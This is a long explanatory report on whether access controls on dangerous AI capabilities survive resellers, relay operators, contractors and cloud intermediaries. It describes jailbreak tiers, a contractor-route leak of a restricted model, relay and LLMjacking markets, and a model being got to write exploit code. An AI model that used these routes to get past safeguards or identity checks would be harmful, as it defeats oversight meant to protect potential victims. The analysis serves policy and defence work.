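# Do access controls on dangerous AI capabilities hold when resellers, fine-tuners and financiers share the control?

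## What is an access control on an AI capability, and who holds its parts?

An access control on an AI capability is any rule or mechanism that determines who may use the capability, for what purpose, and who monitors that use. Companies that train advanced AI models ("developers") apply such controls mainly to computer intrusion and to biological research that could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT and the GPT models, publish their access rules in some detail.

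Most customers of these companies never hold a copy of the model. A model is a huge set of learned numbers, called weights, stored on servers in a data centre. The customer's software sends a request to those servers through an API (application programming interface) and receives text back. Since every request passes through the developer's systems, the developer can check, refuse or record it.

That simple picture applies when customers buy directly from the developer, but many reach the models through cloud companies, resellers or other firms' apps. An intermediary is any party between the developer and the end user that can pass on, alter or withhold access, and each one holds part of the control.

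### What the developers restrict

Finding a flaw in software is the first step in both repairing and attacking it. Anthropic's strongest models for this work are called Mythos. In a company test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 already published vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Security people call such a capability dual-use, since a bank's security team wants it and so does a gang that plans to extort the bank.

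In July 2026 Anthropic sorted the cyber requests it blocks into two groups. "Prohibited use" covers work with little or no legitimate purpose, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, and nobody can get an exception through the ordinary application form. "High-risk dual use" covers work such as exploiting vulnerabilities and building attack tools, which Anthropic blocks by default, but defenders can apply for an exception. In biology, Anthropic blocks most research tasks on the public model, and laboratories that need more access can apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

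Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic reserves for vetted users, are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous generation also describes two configurations of one model. A setting on the account therefore controls access to the restricted capability, and whoever gets hold of the account can use whatever the setting allows. OpenAI similarly relaxes refusals on its general models for vetted users. It also trains separate models for security work, the latest of which it announced in November 2026 in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

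### The layers of control

Custody of the weights comes first because the other layers depend on it. Anyone who has the weights can run and retrain the model on their own machines, where the checks on the developer's servers don't apply. Developers of restricted models therefore keep the weights on servers that they or their cloud partners run. Developers of open-weight models choose to give up this layer by letting anyone download the weights.

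The next controls are account identity and region rules. A customer signs up with an email address and a means of payment, and developers publish lists of the countries they serve. An ordinary account may not show a customer's nationality. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the country. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone and restored general access to Fable 5 only on 1 July, after the government had lifted the controls.

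Developers also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. This behavior is encoded in the weights, so anyone who receives the weights receives it too, and further training can change it.

Safeguard classifiers do most of the visible blocking. They are smaller AI models that screen requests and answers during an exchange. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block many requests that it believes are harmless, and calls this zone the safety margin. A jailbreak, which is a trick for getting past the classifiers, will therefore often unlock only harmless tasks in the margin. Anthropic ranks jailbreaks by how much they unlock: minor ones reach only into the margin, narrow harmful ones unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. It had seen no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the end of June 2026, though it thinks that probably no model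 can ever be fully jailbreak-proof.

When a safety classifier is set with a wide margin, it also blocks some honest users' legitimate requests. The June export controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic responded with a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more routine coding and debugging. In November the company reported about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and described the safeguards as equally robust. Outsiders will find that claim hard to check, because a count of blocks doesn't include the harmful requests that the classifier missed.

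Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests or accounts, so developers keep records and review them. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This monitoring can't stop the first harmful answer, but it can stop later ones if the developer can tell that the same person is making the requests.

Trusted access loosens the controls for people and organisations that a developer has vetted. The developer lifts some of the classifier blocks for them, or lets them use a model that the public can't.

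Contract terms and law form the outermost layer. Terms of service forbid certain uses and usually forbid sharing access with others. Export controls and computer-crime statutes add penalties. These rules give the developer or a government grounds to end someone's access or punish them later, but they don't block a request on its way to the server.

Anthropic acknowledges that no single layer gives perfect protection and relies on the combination, an approach it calls defence in depth. Most of what outsiders know about how strong that combination is comes from the companies selling the models. That includes Anthropic's report that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

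### Who holds the parts

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, sorted the participants in AI supply chains into six roles to examine who can put a harm right after it has happened: infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, user-facing firms and users. Analyzing access control requires a slightly different list, based on what each party can grant or withhold.

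- The developer sets the original restrictions, and can open or close any account that buys from it directly.
- A cloud company, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, runs the model in its own data centres for its own customers. It can admit or drop those customers, and it can supply or fail to supply the records that the developer needs for monitoring.
- An aggregator sells many developers' models through a single account, and can let in customers whom the developer never meets.
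- An application maker builds the model into a product, and decides what users may ask and how much of the answer they see.
- A contractor works inside the systems of a developer or an approved customer. It has no right to grant access but may be able to share it anyway: in April 2026 unauthorised users reached an early Mythos model through a third-party vendor's environment, as California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) recounts from press reports.
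- A fine-tuning company trains an existing model further on new data, and can strengthen its refusals or wear them away.
- A host of open weights stores files for download. It can demand a sign-up or take a file down, but it can't recall copies.
- A financier (an investor, lender or owner) can supply or refuse the money that a developer or intermediary runs on, and can attach conditions to it.

Cloud companies also affect who can use a model and how much its developer can see of that use. Anthropic normally requires that its staff be able to review automated safety flags on the accounts of vetted security users. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support such review, so on Bedrock Anthropic opens its vetted scheme only to organisations whose records it has already agreed not to keep. On Google's Agent Platform, the customer has to switch on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each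 model and location. The website Botcrawl reports that OpenAI has warned that it has less direct sight of the user and the purpose of a request on third-party platforms.

Governments are partly outside this list. Hopkins and colleagues treated regulators as outsiders who had so far done little to shape the chain. That was fair in 2025, but a year later one US government order took two models offline worldwide.

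Whether more holders make a control stronger depends on how their powers combine. All of them may have to agree before the capability is released (control in series), or any one of them may be able to release it alone (control in parallel).

### Access, outputs and weights

An intermediary can redistribute three different things, and the chances of getting them back differ a good deal.

Access is the ability to send requests and receive answers. Someone who shares a login or resells an account passes that access on. The model stays where it was, the classifiers still run on each request, and the developer can cut off the account once it notices the sharing or resale.

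Outputs are the model's answers. A customer can forward a finished exploit, a list of flaws or a million pages of worked solutions, and the developer can't recall any of it. A single answer conveys only what somebody asked for, but a large enough collection can be used to train another model, a practice called distillation. Distillation is one of the topics that Anthropic's Fable 5 hands over to a weaker model, along with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*.

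Weights carry the whole capability. Their holder needs no account and leaves no record with the developer.

Anthropic treats security firms that share a model's outputs differently from those that share access to the model. In a managed service, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* defines it, the firm's own staff use the model on a client's behalf, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic accepts applications for these services and for "constrained" defensive products, whose users can't direct the model. It has no application process yet for products that let customers write their own prompts.

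### One request, followed through

The outline below follows a request from a customer who buys directly from Anthropic and wants the model to write an exploit for a known flaw in an office router.

1. The customer opens an account, accepts the terms and pays. Identity and region rules act here, and the contract begins to bind.
2. The customer's software sends the request together with a credential that identifies the account. The developer's servers check the credential and look up the permissions that go with it. Trusted access takes effect at this point.
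3. A classifier screens the request. Exploit writing falls in a blocked category, so on Fable 5.2 an ordinary customer gets no further: Anthropic routes the request to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.
4. A customer with approval for offensive testing sends the same request to Mythos 5.2, where Anthropic has adjusted the classifiers to let such work pass. The model computes an answer on servers that hold the weights, and only the answer will leave them. The trained refusals act now, since the model may still decline.
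5. A classifier screens the answer as well.
6. The text reaches the customer. From here on, only contract and law follow it.
7. Anthropic keeps the exchange, unless it has exempted the customer from retention. Automated systems and staff can look for patterns across accounts, and the company can narrow or withdraw the customer's access.

The account check, trusted access and the later monitoring depend on knowing who the customer is. The classifiers and the trained refusals respond to the text, regardless of who sent it.

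### Trusted access in late 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos Preview under the name Project Glasswing, and by June about 200 firms had access, as Fortune (2026) reported. In October it turned its existing Cyber Verification Program into a three-tier scheme open to applications. OpenAI had started Trusted Access for Cyber in February, with automated identity verification for individuals and more permissive models for a few partners, according to its later announcement of further tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI split Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into a Blue and a Red tier. It also reports that Astra, the general model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra, had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing.

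The table gives the terms Anthropic and OpenAI published in November and early December 2026. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations; individuals on paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Identity check; no default cap on users |
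| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Proof of security work, background checks; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Review together with the US government; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations; individuals on paid plans | Fewer refusals on several general models for defensive work; Astra keeps its standard safeguards | Review by OpenAI; for individuals, an identity check and a physical security key |
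| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on general models, Astra included; GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls |

In the spring, only invited organisations could use a Mythos model, but individuals can now apply. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. Reviewers can check a passport in that time but can hardly learn much about a person's intentions, so this tier presumably relies more on identity checks and monitoring than on judgement of character. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the programme, through Claude Security, a product with the fixed purpose of scanning code for vulnerabilities.

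OpenAI has stricter written rules about passing access on. It forbids resale, proxying, embedding and any downstream use of Daybreak by third parties, and tells customers to keep it out of projects that serve the public. The reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them, and on recent models customers must also request them explicitly in each API call. However, OpenAI has a partner programme that lets approved firms build the same models into security products and managed services. Both companies thus ban redistribution in general but license it in particular cases, so their control depends a good deal on how well they know the licensee.

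An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for rejecting an applicant, several of which concern people other than the applicant. Anthropic weighs the risk that someone will divert the capability or that a government will compel access to it. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These judgements also matter commercially. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, June 2026) describes the two companies as a new centre of power that helps decide which defenders get the best tools.

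### Five meanings of "effective"

People who argue over whether a control works often use different standards. There are at least five, and a control can meet one and fail another.

A control may completely deny use of the capability to people without approval. Anthropic did this for foreign nationals in June 2026, but it also denied use to everyone else.

An access control may delay the use of a capability. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* gives this as the purpose of Glasswing, which was meant to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. The delay helps only to the extent that defenders use it, and it ends when another developer releases a comparable model with fewer restrictions.

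An access control may increase the money, skill or effort needed to use a capability. Anthropic says its classifiers make a successful jailbreak costly and laborious to produce. Such a control could fail against a well-funded intelligence service and still keep out nearly everyone else.

An access control may limit the scale of use. The caps of 75 and 25 users do this explicitly. If a customer on Anthropic's API console exceeds the cap, all of that customer's workspaces lose the special access until the number of users falls back within the cap. A limit on scale matters most for work that an attacker wants to repeat against thousands of targets.

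Lastly, a control may let the developer identify the user. If a vetted user turns to crime, denial has failed, but the developer still has a verified identity and, usually, a month of records. Identification can fail instead when a customer uses a relay, an unauthorised reseller's server that forwards requests through accounts in other names. The classifiers may still screen every request, but the developer does not know who the customer is.

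## How does access reach people the developer did not approve?

Unapproved people get access to a restricted model when someone shares, sells or steals that access. Sharing takes the fewest people, and an incident at one of Anthropic's contractors in April 2026 suggests that it can happen even when the list of approved users is short.

### The Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations, on 7 April 2026. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) counts 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and about 40 other organisations. Tech Brew's *random discord group got anthropic mythos before cisa* (2026) puts the total at 40-plus.

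Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and on a person familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity. That person provided screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity, according to the passages quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). The forum's members look for information about unreleased AI models, and Bloomberg reported that they had also accessed other unreleased Anthropic models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

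An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a third-party vendor's environment, and had no sign that the activity extended beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. The spokesperson did not say whether the access took place as described.

The accounts also differ on when the group got in. Most say 7 April, but *Rogue users allegedly access Anthropic’s restricted Claude Mythos model* (Doyle, 2026) reports that the group made many attempts after the model's debut before it succeeded. The same article says the group gained access on the day of the announcement, and both statements can be true only if all the attempts fell within a few hours. According to Tech Brew, the 7 April date came from the group itself, and a forum devoted to unreleased models has some reason to claim the earliest date it can. Bloomberg published on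 21 April, and Anthropic confirmed the investigation the next day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

The live demonstration is fairly good evidence that the group had the model when it spoke to Bloomberg. The start date and the harmless purpose rest on the group's word. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the group still had access when Bloomberg reported the story. If all of that is accurate, neither Anthropic nor the contractor stopped two weeks of regular use by people neither had approved.

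Quiroz-Gutierrez also interviewed David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, who thought a leak was bound to happen. Lindner reckoned that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access, and that each addition made a leak more likely. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was how easy this case had been. His point about numbers is plausible, but a shorter list of Glasswing partners wouldn't have closed the reported route, which ran through a supplier to Anthropic. The people who could leak access include everyone who works inside the systems of the developer, its suppliers and its approved customers. The control operated in parallel here, since access through the contractor's environment was enough on its own.

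### The relay market as a supply chain

Far more people buy unapproved access than get it from a friend, and sellers operate fairly openly. Anthropic and OpenAI don't allow the use of their models in China, but a large trade in relays gives programmers there access anyway. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), which the newsletter ChinaTalk published in May, gives the fullest description of this trade. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, drew on informal conversations, public discussions among Chinese developers and desk research, so she can describe how the trade works but not how large each part is.

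Anthropic has raised the barriers to Chinese users several times. It requires a foreign phone number and payment card at sign-up. In September 2025 it barred any entity more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever the entity operates. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian argues that each of these checks created a business for people who could supply what it required.

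Suppliers at the top of the chain sell accounts in bulk, or the phone numbers, payment cards and identities needed to open them. When a developer requires a live face check, Qian reports, some agents recruit people in lower-income countries to pass it in person. Her evidence is informal, but she points to a documented precedent, a black market in iris scans for the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, where traders sold scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30 each. Anyone who lends their face this way also risks the buyer reusing it to open bank accounts or commit fraud in their name.

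Relay operators buy from these suppliers and serve their customers from a pool of accounts. They take payment in yuan and replace accounts as developers close them. A relay looks much like a legitimate aggregator to customers, but an aggregator has a contract with the developer and charges roughly the standard rate.

Secondary resellers buy access wholesale from the operators and repackage it for individuals. Qian's customers include students, professors, hobbyists, individual programmers and companies that route their internal work through a relay. Some customers build the access into their own products, whose users may not know that their requests go through a relay. The developer does not know that these users exist.

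Feldman (2026), Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao describe an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants spend their days selling access to American models, including Claude and ChatGPT. Their article, *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in November in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The sellers advertise openly, take yuan and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. Six tenants are too few to establish the size of the national market, but they show that some sellers feel safe enough to rent an office, although Chinese rules forbid AI services that haven't registered and passed a security assessment. Qian found that the authorities mostly leave small operators alone and that the risk grows with the size of the business.

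An investigation by Team Cymru, a company that sells intelligence about internet threats, gives some independent support for Qian's division of labour. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Team Cymru found 26 commercial sponsors on the public page of the most common relay software. Fifteen sold access to AI models through relays, seven sold connections that disguise where traffic comes from, and two sold accounts. The other two were a content delivery network for relay traffic and a reseller of image and video generation. Businesses in different links of the chain were advertising to each other, much as Qian describes.

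American officials and developers have mostly discussed these networks as tools that Chinese laboratories use for distillation campaigns. Qian thinks they misunderstand the trade, because the laboratories are a handful of customers in a much larger market of people who want help with their code. If she is right, action against a few laboratories would leave most of the demand in place.

### Why relay access costs less than the official price

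Developers bill API customers by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Qian says relays typically charge one yuan (about 14 cents) for tokens that would cost a dollar from Anthropic. Qian puts the usual discount at 70 to 90%, and Okta, which sells login and identity software, found the same range in offers it examined in the summer of 2026.

A programmer in Beijing who uses a relay pays less for access than an approved customer in Boston. This is unusual, because a ban normally raises a product's price as sellers charge more to cover their risk.

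Suppose a customer pays an operator $15 for tokens that cost $100 at the official rate. An operator who paid the official rate would lose $85. To make a profit, the operator must get the tokens for less than $15, deliver something cheaper than the customer ordered, or earn money from the customer in some other way. Chinese developers call combining all three "one fish, three meals". The table lists the main ways operators cover the gap and who loses from each.

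| How the operator covers the gap | Who bears the cost | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional credit for new customers | Developer or cloud company | Operators advertise it; Okta thinks fraudulent sign-ups probable |
| Flat-rate subscriptions divided among many people | Developer | Qian, from public discussions |
| Stolen cards and unpaid bills | Cardholder, bank or developer | Qian can't verify how large a share this is |
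| Other companies' AI products, such as support chatbots | The company that runs the product | Forum posts and one investigator's research |
| A cheaper model in place of the one ordered | Customer | Outside researchers have measured it at some relays |
| Sale of customers' requests and answers | Customer, through lost privacy | Developers assert it; nobody has verified that it is systematic |

Anthropic's most expensive personal plan costs a flat $200 a month, and heavy use of it would cost far more at the per-token price. A developer can presumably offer such a plan because most subscribers leave part of their allowance unused. A relay that shares one subscription among many customers uses up the part that a single subscriber would usually leave.

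Some operators don't buy tokens at all. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026), which summarises research by Matt Lenhard published on the website Vectoral, concludes that fraudsters hardly care where tokens come from as long as they cost next to nothing. A single abused trial account yields little before the developer notices it, so operators rely on automation and volume. This fraud also affects bystanders. Simon Willison, a software developer and independent commentator, wrote after reading Lenhard that he had become even more cautious about putting his own AI applications online because strangers might run up the bill, and he asks developers for strict spending caps (Willison, 2026).

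The disputed part of the economics is the sale of logs, the operator's records of what customers asked and what the model answered. Qian argues that cheap supply and substituted models can bring a price below the official one, but that charging 10% or even 5% of the official price also requires income from the logs. Several Chinese developers have also said publicly that the markup only attracts customers and the profit comes from the logs. Long coding sessions would be useful training data, but Qian says nobody has verified whether operators systematically collect and sell logs, or to whom.

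Okta's research gives a reason to doubt that resellers need to sell customer logs to profit at low prices. One service it examined charged 5 to 15% of the official per-token price, which its operator attributed to promotional credit on accounts it had bought. The operator's explanation may be incomplete. But tokens that cost nothing are profitable at any price, so a very low price doesn't show that an operator is selling its customers' data. The operator can still read that data, because every request has to pass through its server in a form that the model can answer.

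*Why are the tokens so cheap in China*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, repeats speculation that a Chinese AI company runs a popular free relay to collect data. It also says Claude Opus 4.8 costs $7.50 per million output tokens at the most reputable relays, while a leading Chinese model costs $4.20. The post doesn't document either claim. If the prices are about right, though, relays are selling an American model at a price close enough to the local one to compete with Chinese developers in their home market.

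The lowest advertised price comes from Lenhard's research. skybrian's *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* reproduces a passage about a package that offered $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. The passage incorrectly converts this to about $0.13 of usage per dollar spent. The price was actually about 0.13 yuan per dollar of credit, or under two US cents, a discount of about 98%. The offer appeared on a price-comparison site run by an operator, and a listing doesn't prove that buyers received what they paid for. Such a low price also gives customers reason to question which model they are using.

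So region and identity rules have not made access expensive for these customers. But Okta notes that they can suddenly lose service when a developer closes accounts, may get a weaker model, and expose every prompt to the seller. A hobbyist may not mind these problems, but a bank would, and so would a criminal who thought about what the operator could do with a record of his requests.

### Why closing one operator leaves the rest standing

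According to Qian, most participants own only one or two links in the supply chain and almost nobody runs all of it, which makes the trade hard to stop. When a developer closes an operator's accounts, the operator uses others from its pool or buys more. If the operator gives up, its suppliers still have accounts to sell and its customers still want access. Those customers can quickly find another relay through public listings, which rank relays by current price and reliability. Qian writes that the supply chain can set up a replacement within hours. She doesn't cite any case where this time was measured, and it probably varies with the size of the operator.

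The suppliers and operators offer parallel routes to access, so an enforcer has to close all of them to stop a customer who needs only one. Team Cymru's measurements of where relays run also support this. The first 10,867 relays it confirmed were on 457 networks, and no hosting provider accounted for more than about 11% of them. If the largest host had removed all its relays, roughly nine in ten of the total would have kept working.

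The software is much more concentrated. Of those relays, 9,456 ran one program and 1,353 ran an older program by the same author, together over 99% of the total. The software would still be hard to cut off, because both programs are public and other people have made more than 8,000 copies of the newer one. Taking down the original page would also leave every installed relay running.

After Okta reported one of the services it had studied, the network company Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the service's main site. By 16 July 2026, Cloudflare had declined to act against a second address that belonged to the same operation. The response covered only half of the service, even though Cloudflare was the network company behind both addresses.

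Tightening controls in one place can also push the abuse to another. Lenhard expects that as developers introduce identity checks, resellers will turn to the companies that build products on top of the models, whose checks are often weaker. He calls this a hunch, but it makes economic sense, since an operator who needs cheap tokens will look for the weakest controls. Hackaday draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same research, that anything that raises the cost of getting tokens cuts into the resellers' margin. Both can be true, because a developer that raises the cost can protect itself while sending the trade elsewhere.

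Any real answer from Claude must come from servers that Anthropic or one of its cloud partners runs, however many relays it passes through. The cloud partners have their own sign-up procedures and promotional credit. Okta judged that the service with the bought accounts had probably reached Claude through fraudulent registrations at Amazon's cloud. A second service published a sample answer whose format suggested Google's cloud, but when Okta tested the service, its answers didn't have that format. In either case, Anthropic may never have dealt with the account holders.

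### Counting relays, users and traffic

Three groups have tried to measure the relay market, and each counted something different.

Team Cymru confirmed the 10,867 relay servers mentioned above in eight days of internet scanning data, and its total later grew to more than 80,000. The growth may partly reflect more searching or better recognition of relays, so it isn't safe to conclude that the trade grew sevenfold. The count also doesn't measure the number of businesses or users. Some Chinese programmers run their own relay to avoid trusting a stranger with their code, and Qian notes that a few have published guides for doing the same. A personal relay might serve three friends, while a commercial one might serve thousands of people.

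The count may also be too low if Team Cymru identified relays mainly by their software, since it would have missed operators who use programs it did not know how to recognise. According to Willison's summary of Lenhard's research, the market relies mainly on different programs from those that ran on nearly all of Team Cymru's first relays.

Team Cymru then looked at traffic in one cluster of 304 relays hosted in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7. That is around 13 addresses per relay, though a whole office can share one address and one person can use several. The 304 relays are less than 3% of even the first count, and there is no evidence that the rest behave the same way.

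Seventeen of the relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and received 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. The investigators said this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they couldn't tell whether it was distillation, which means training a model on Claude's answers, because they couldn't see the prompts or the answers. Coding assistants would produce the same ratio, because they often send large parts of a project with each question and get a few lines back. Someone distilling Claude would presumably want more answers per byte of question. The traffic shows that the relays were in use but provides very little evidence of their purpose.

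Okta found customer counts for two services whose operators had mistakenly left their user totals public. One had 881 users, 872 of them "active", and the other had fewer than 1,000. These numbers came from the operators' own systems, so they are more reliable than advertised figures, but Okta couldn't check what "active" meant. An operator who counts 99% of users as active probably defines the word loosely. Okta had found just over half a dozen services on underground forums and messaging platforms, which it describes as a fraction of what exists. It also thought the Chinese-language services were more numerous and much larger than the English-language ones.

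These figures should not be combined, because Okta's two services advertised for paying customers, while an unknown share of Team Cymru's relays never advertised at all. Multiplying 881 users by 80,000 relays gives about 70 million people, which is not a credible estimate.

Okta also reports more than 105,000 suspicious attempts to sign up at a single AI company, from 251 internet addresses, between June 2023 and July 2026. That is only about 93 attempts a day, and the figure doesn't show how many accounts were created. The company makes videos, which has little to do with hacking or biology. The case does illustrate how sellers exploit free trials and each other's customers. One vendor sold Okta's researchers an account for $40, falsely promising that it would turn into a paid membership after the trial. A criminal forum had already banned the vendor for cheating buyers.

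Lenhard counted website visits and collected prices. The ten busiest relays he tracks draw a combined 3.6 million visits a month, but a customer who checked a balance every day would make about 30 visits, so as few as 120,000 people could account for the total. The number of requests can't be inferred from visits either, because customers' software sends requests to the relay without anybody opening the website. Lenhard also found price-comparison sites, affiliate schemes that pay for new customers and a daily lottery for access keys. These are better evidence of a mature market than the visits are, because people don't build comparison sites for a handful of sellers. His main source on buyers was a Chinese-language forum thread where they discussed low prices, region restrictions and, in some cases, distillation.

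Okta and Team Cymru both have a commercial interest in their findings. Okta sells the stronger sign-up checks it recommends, and Team Cymru sells the kind of data it used for its scan. That doesn't make their numbers wrong, and Team Cymru gave the relay addresses to the affected AI companies, which can check them. But both firms have a reason to headline the most striking figure, and readers will easily mistake "80,000 relay servers" for 80,000 criminal enterprises.

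For dangerous capabilities, the models that relays sell matter more than the number of relays. The models Okta found on sale were Claude Opus and Sonnet versions and an OpenAI coding model, all of which ordinary customers can buy. Neither Okta nor Qian reports a relay that sold Mythos. The market is therefore strong evidence that people get around region rules and account checks, but much weaker evidence about trusted access.

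Qian argues that a terrorist who wanted help with a biological weapon could plausibly use the same routes as a programmer in Shanghai and avoid being traced. Her argument is sound about anonymity, since the routes exist and cost little. But she doesn't describe a case of this happening, and the terrorist would still have to get the model to answer.

### Stolen access

The most direct way to get access is to steal it by using somebody else's account or server. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after the abbreviation for large language model. A company leaves an AI server open to the internet or accidentally makes a credential public, and a stranger uses the model at the company's expense or sells access to others.

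Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, studied the practice with honeypots, decoys that imitate poorly protected servers and record everyone who attacks them. Techzine's *first large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes an operation that the researchers traced to a single alias. The attribution rests on a control panel that displayed the alias and on infrastructure shared with another site, which is suggestive but does not identify a person. Attempts to exploit an exposed server began within hours of its appearance in the results of public scanning services, so administrators have little time to fix a mistake.

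The security firm GreyNoise also ran decoys and logged 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. Adding this figure to Pillar's total could count the same attackers twice, since they may have visited both sets of decoys. Each session is only an attempt, and one automated program can produce thousands in a night. The sessions are evidence that thieves are looking hard for access, but decoys can't show how many real servers they would have broken into.

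Credential theft could matter more for dangerous capabilities than the discount trade does, even if it involves far fewer people. A relay that pools ordinary accounts can offer only what those accounts allow, but a credential stolen from a vetted security firm would carry that firm's permissions. The thief's activity would appear in the developer's records as that of an approved customer. The honeypot studies don't show that anyone has stolen such a credential. OpenAI requires individuals in its Daybreak Blue tier to use a physical security key, which makes it harder to take over a login. This does less to protect an API credential that software keeps in a file, and Okta warns that any credential someone can copy into a file and share will eventually end up on the grey market.

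## Which safeguards still work when a reseller stands in between?

Behind a relay, safeguards that respond to the text can still work, but those that depend on knowing the customer mostly can't.

According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a reseller checks the credential it issued to the customer, then replaces it with one from an account in its own pool before forwarding the request. The reseller can also change the request or the answer on the way.

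### Safeguards that act on the text

A relay that forwards requests to the real model doesn't run that model, so the trained refusals and safeguard classifiers still apply. Qian writes that American developers don't control inference (the running of the model) for relays' Chinese customers, but that is true only when the operator secretly substitutes another model.

There is some direct evidence that a model's refusals can still reach users through a reseller. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Some answers were refusals, including at a relay that had translated the refusal into another format. In the second of two test rounds, one relay's Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while the official service refused one. But the researchers sent only harmless requests, so they did not measure how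 well the safeguards block dangerous ones. A relay could also add its own instructions to a request and make the model more or less willing to answer, although the developer's classifiers would process the altered text too.

One operator disabled three of the researchers' keys after safety refusals. Wu and colleagues don't know why, but an operator has a reason to drop customers who trigger refusals if the developer can close its accounts. If that was the motive, the operator was enforcing the developer's rules to protect its own business. But one operator is weak evidence for a general pattern.

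### Safeguards that act on the account

Region rules check the country of the relay's server and the details on the relay's account. An identity check verifies whoever opened that account, who may have sold it months ago. A ban closes one account in the relay's pool. All three safeguards can work as the developer intended without affecting the person who wrote the request.

Monitoring still partly works. The developer has the text of each exchange but attributes it to the wrong customer. When a reseller pools accounts, each account carries many people's requests, which may look odd enough to reveal the relay. But one person's requests can also be spread over many accounts, which hides any pattern in them. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, reports that these services also spread traffic over several cloud platforms, which makes malicious activity harder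 to detect and block.

Qian's example is Clio, an Anthropic system that looks for patterns across conversations and accounts. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. Spam is repetitive, so the accounts resembled each other. Someone who split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions and sent them through several accounts would leave a much fainter pattern.

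Trusted access is also tied to the account. If a vetted account ended up in a relay's pool, the developer would apply that account's relaxed classifiers to every customer the operator served through it. The developer's inability to identify customers would then also weaken the safeguards that act on text.

### What authorised intermediaries see and owe

Cloud companies, aggregators and application makers differ from relays mainly in that the developer knows who they are and has a contract with them.

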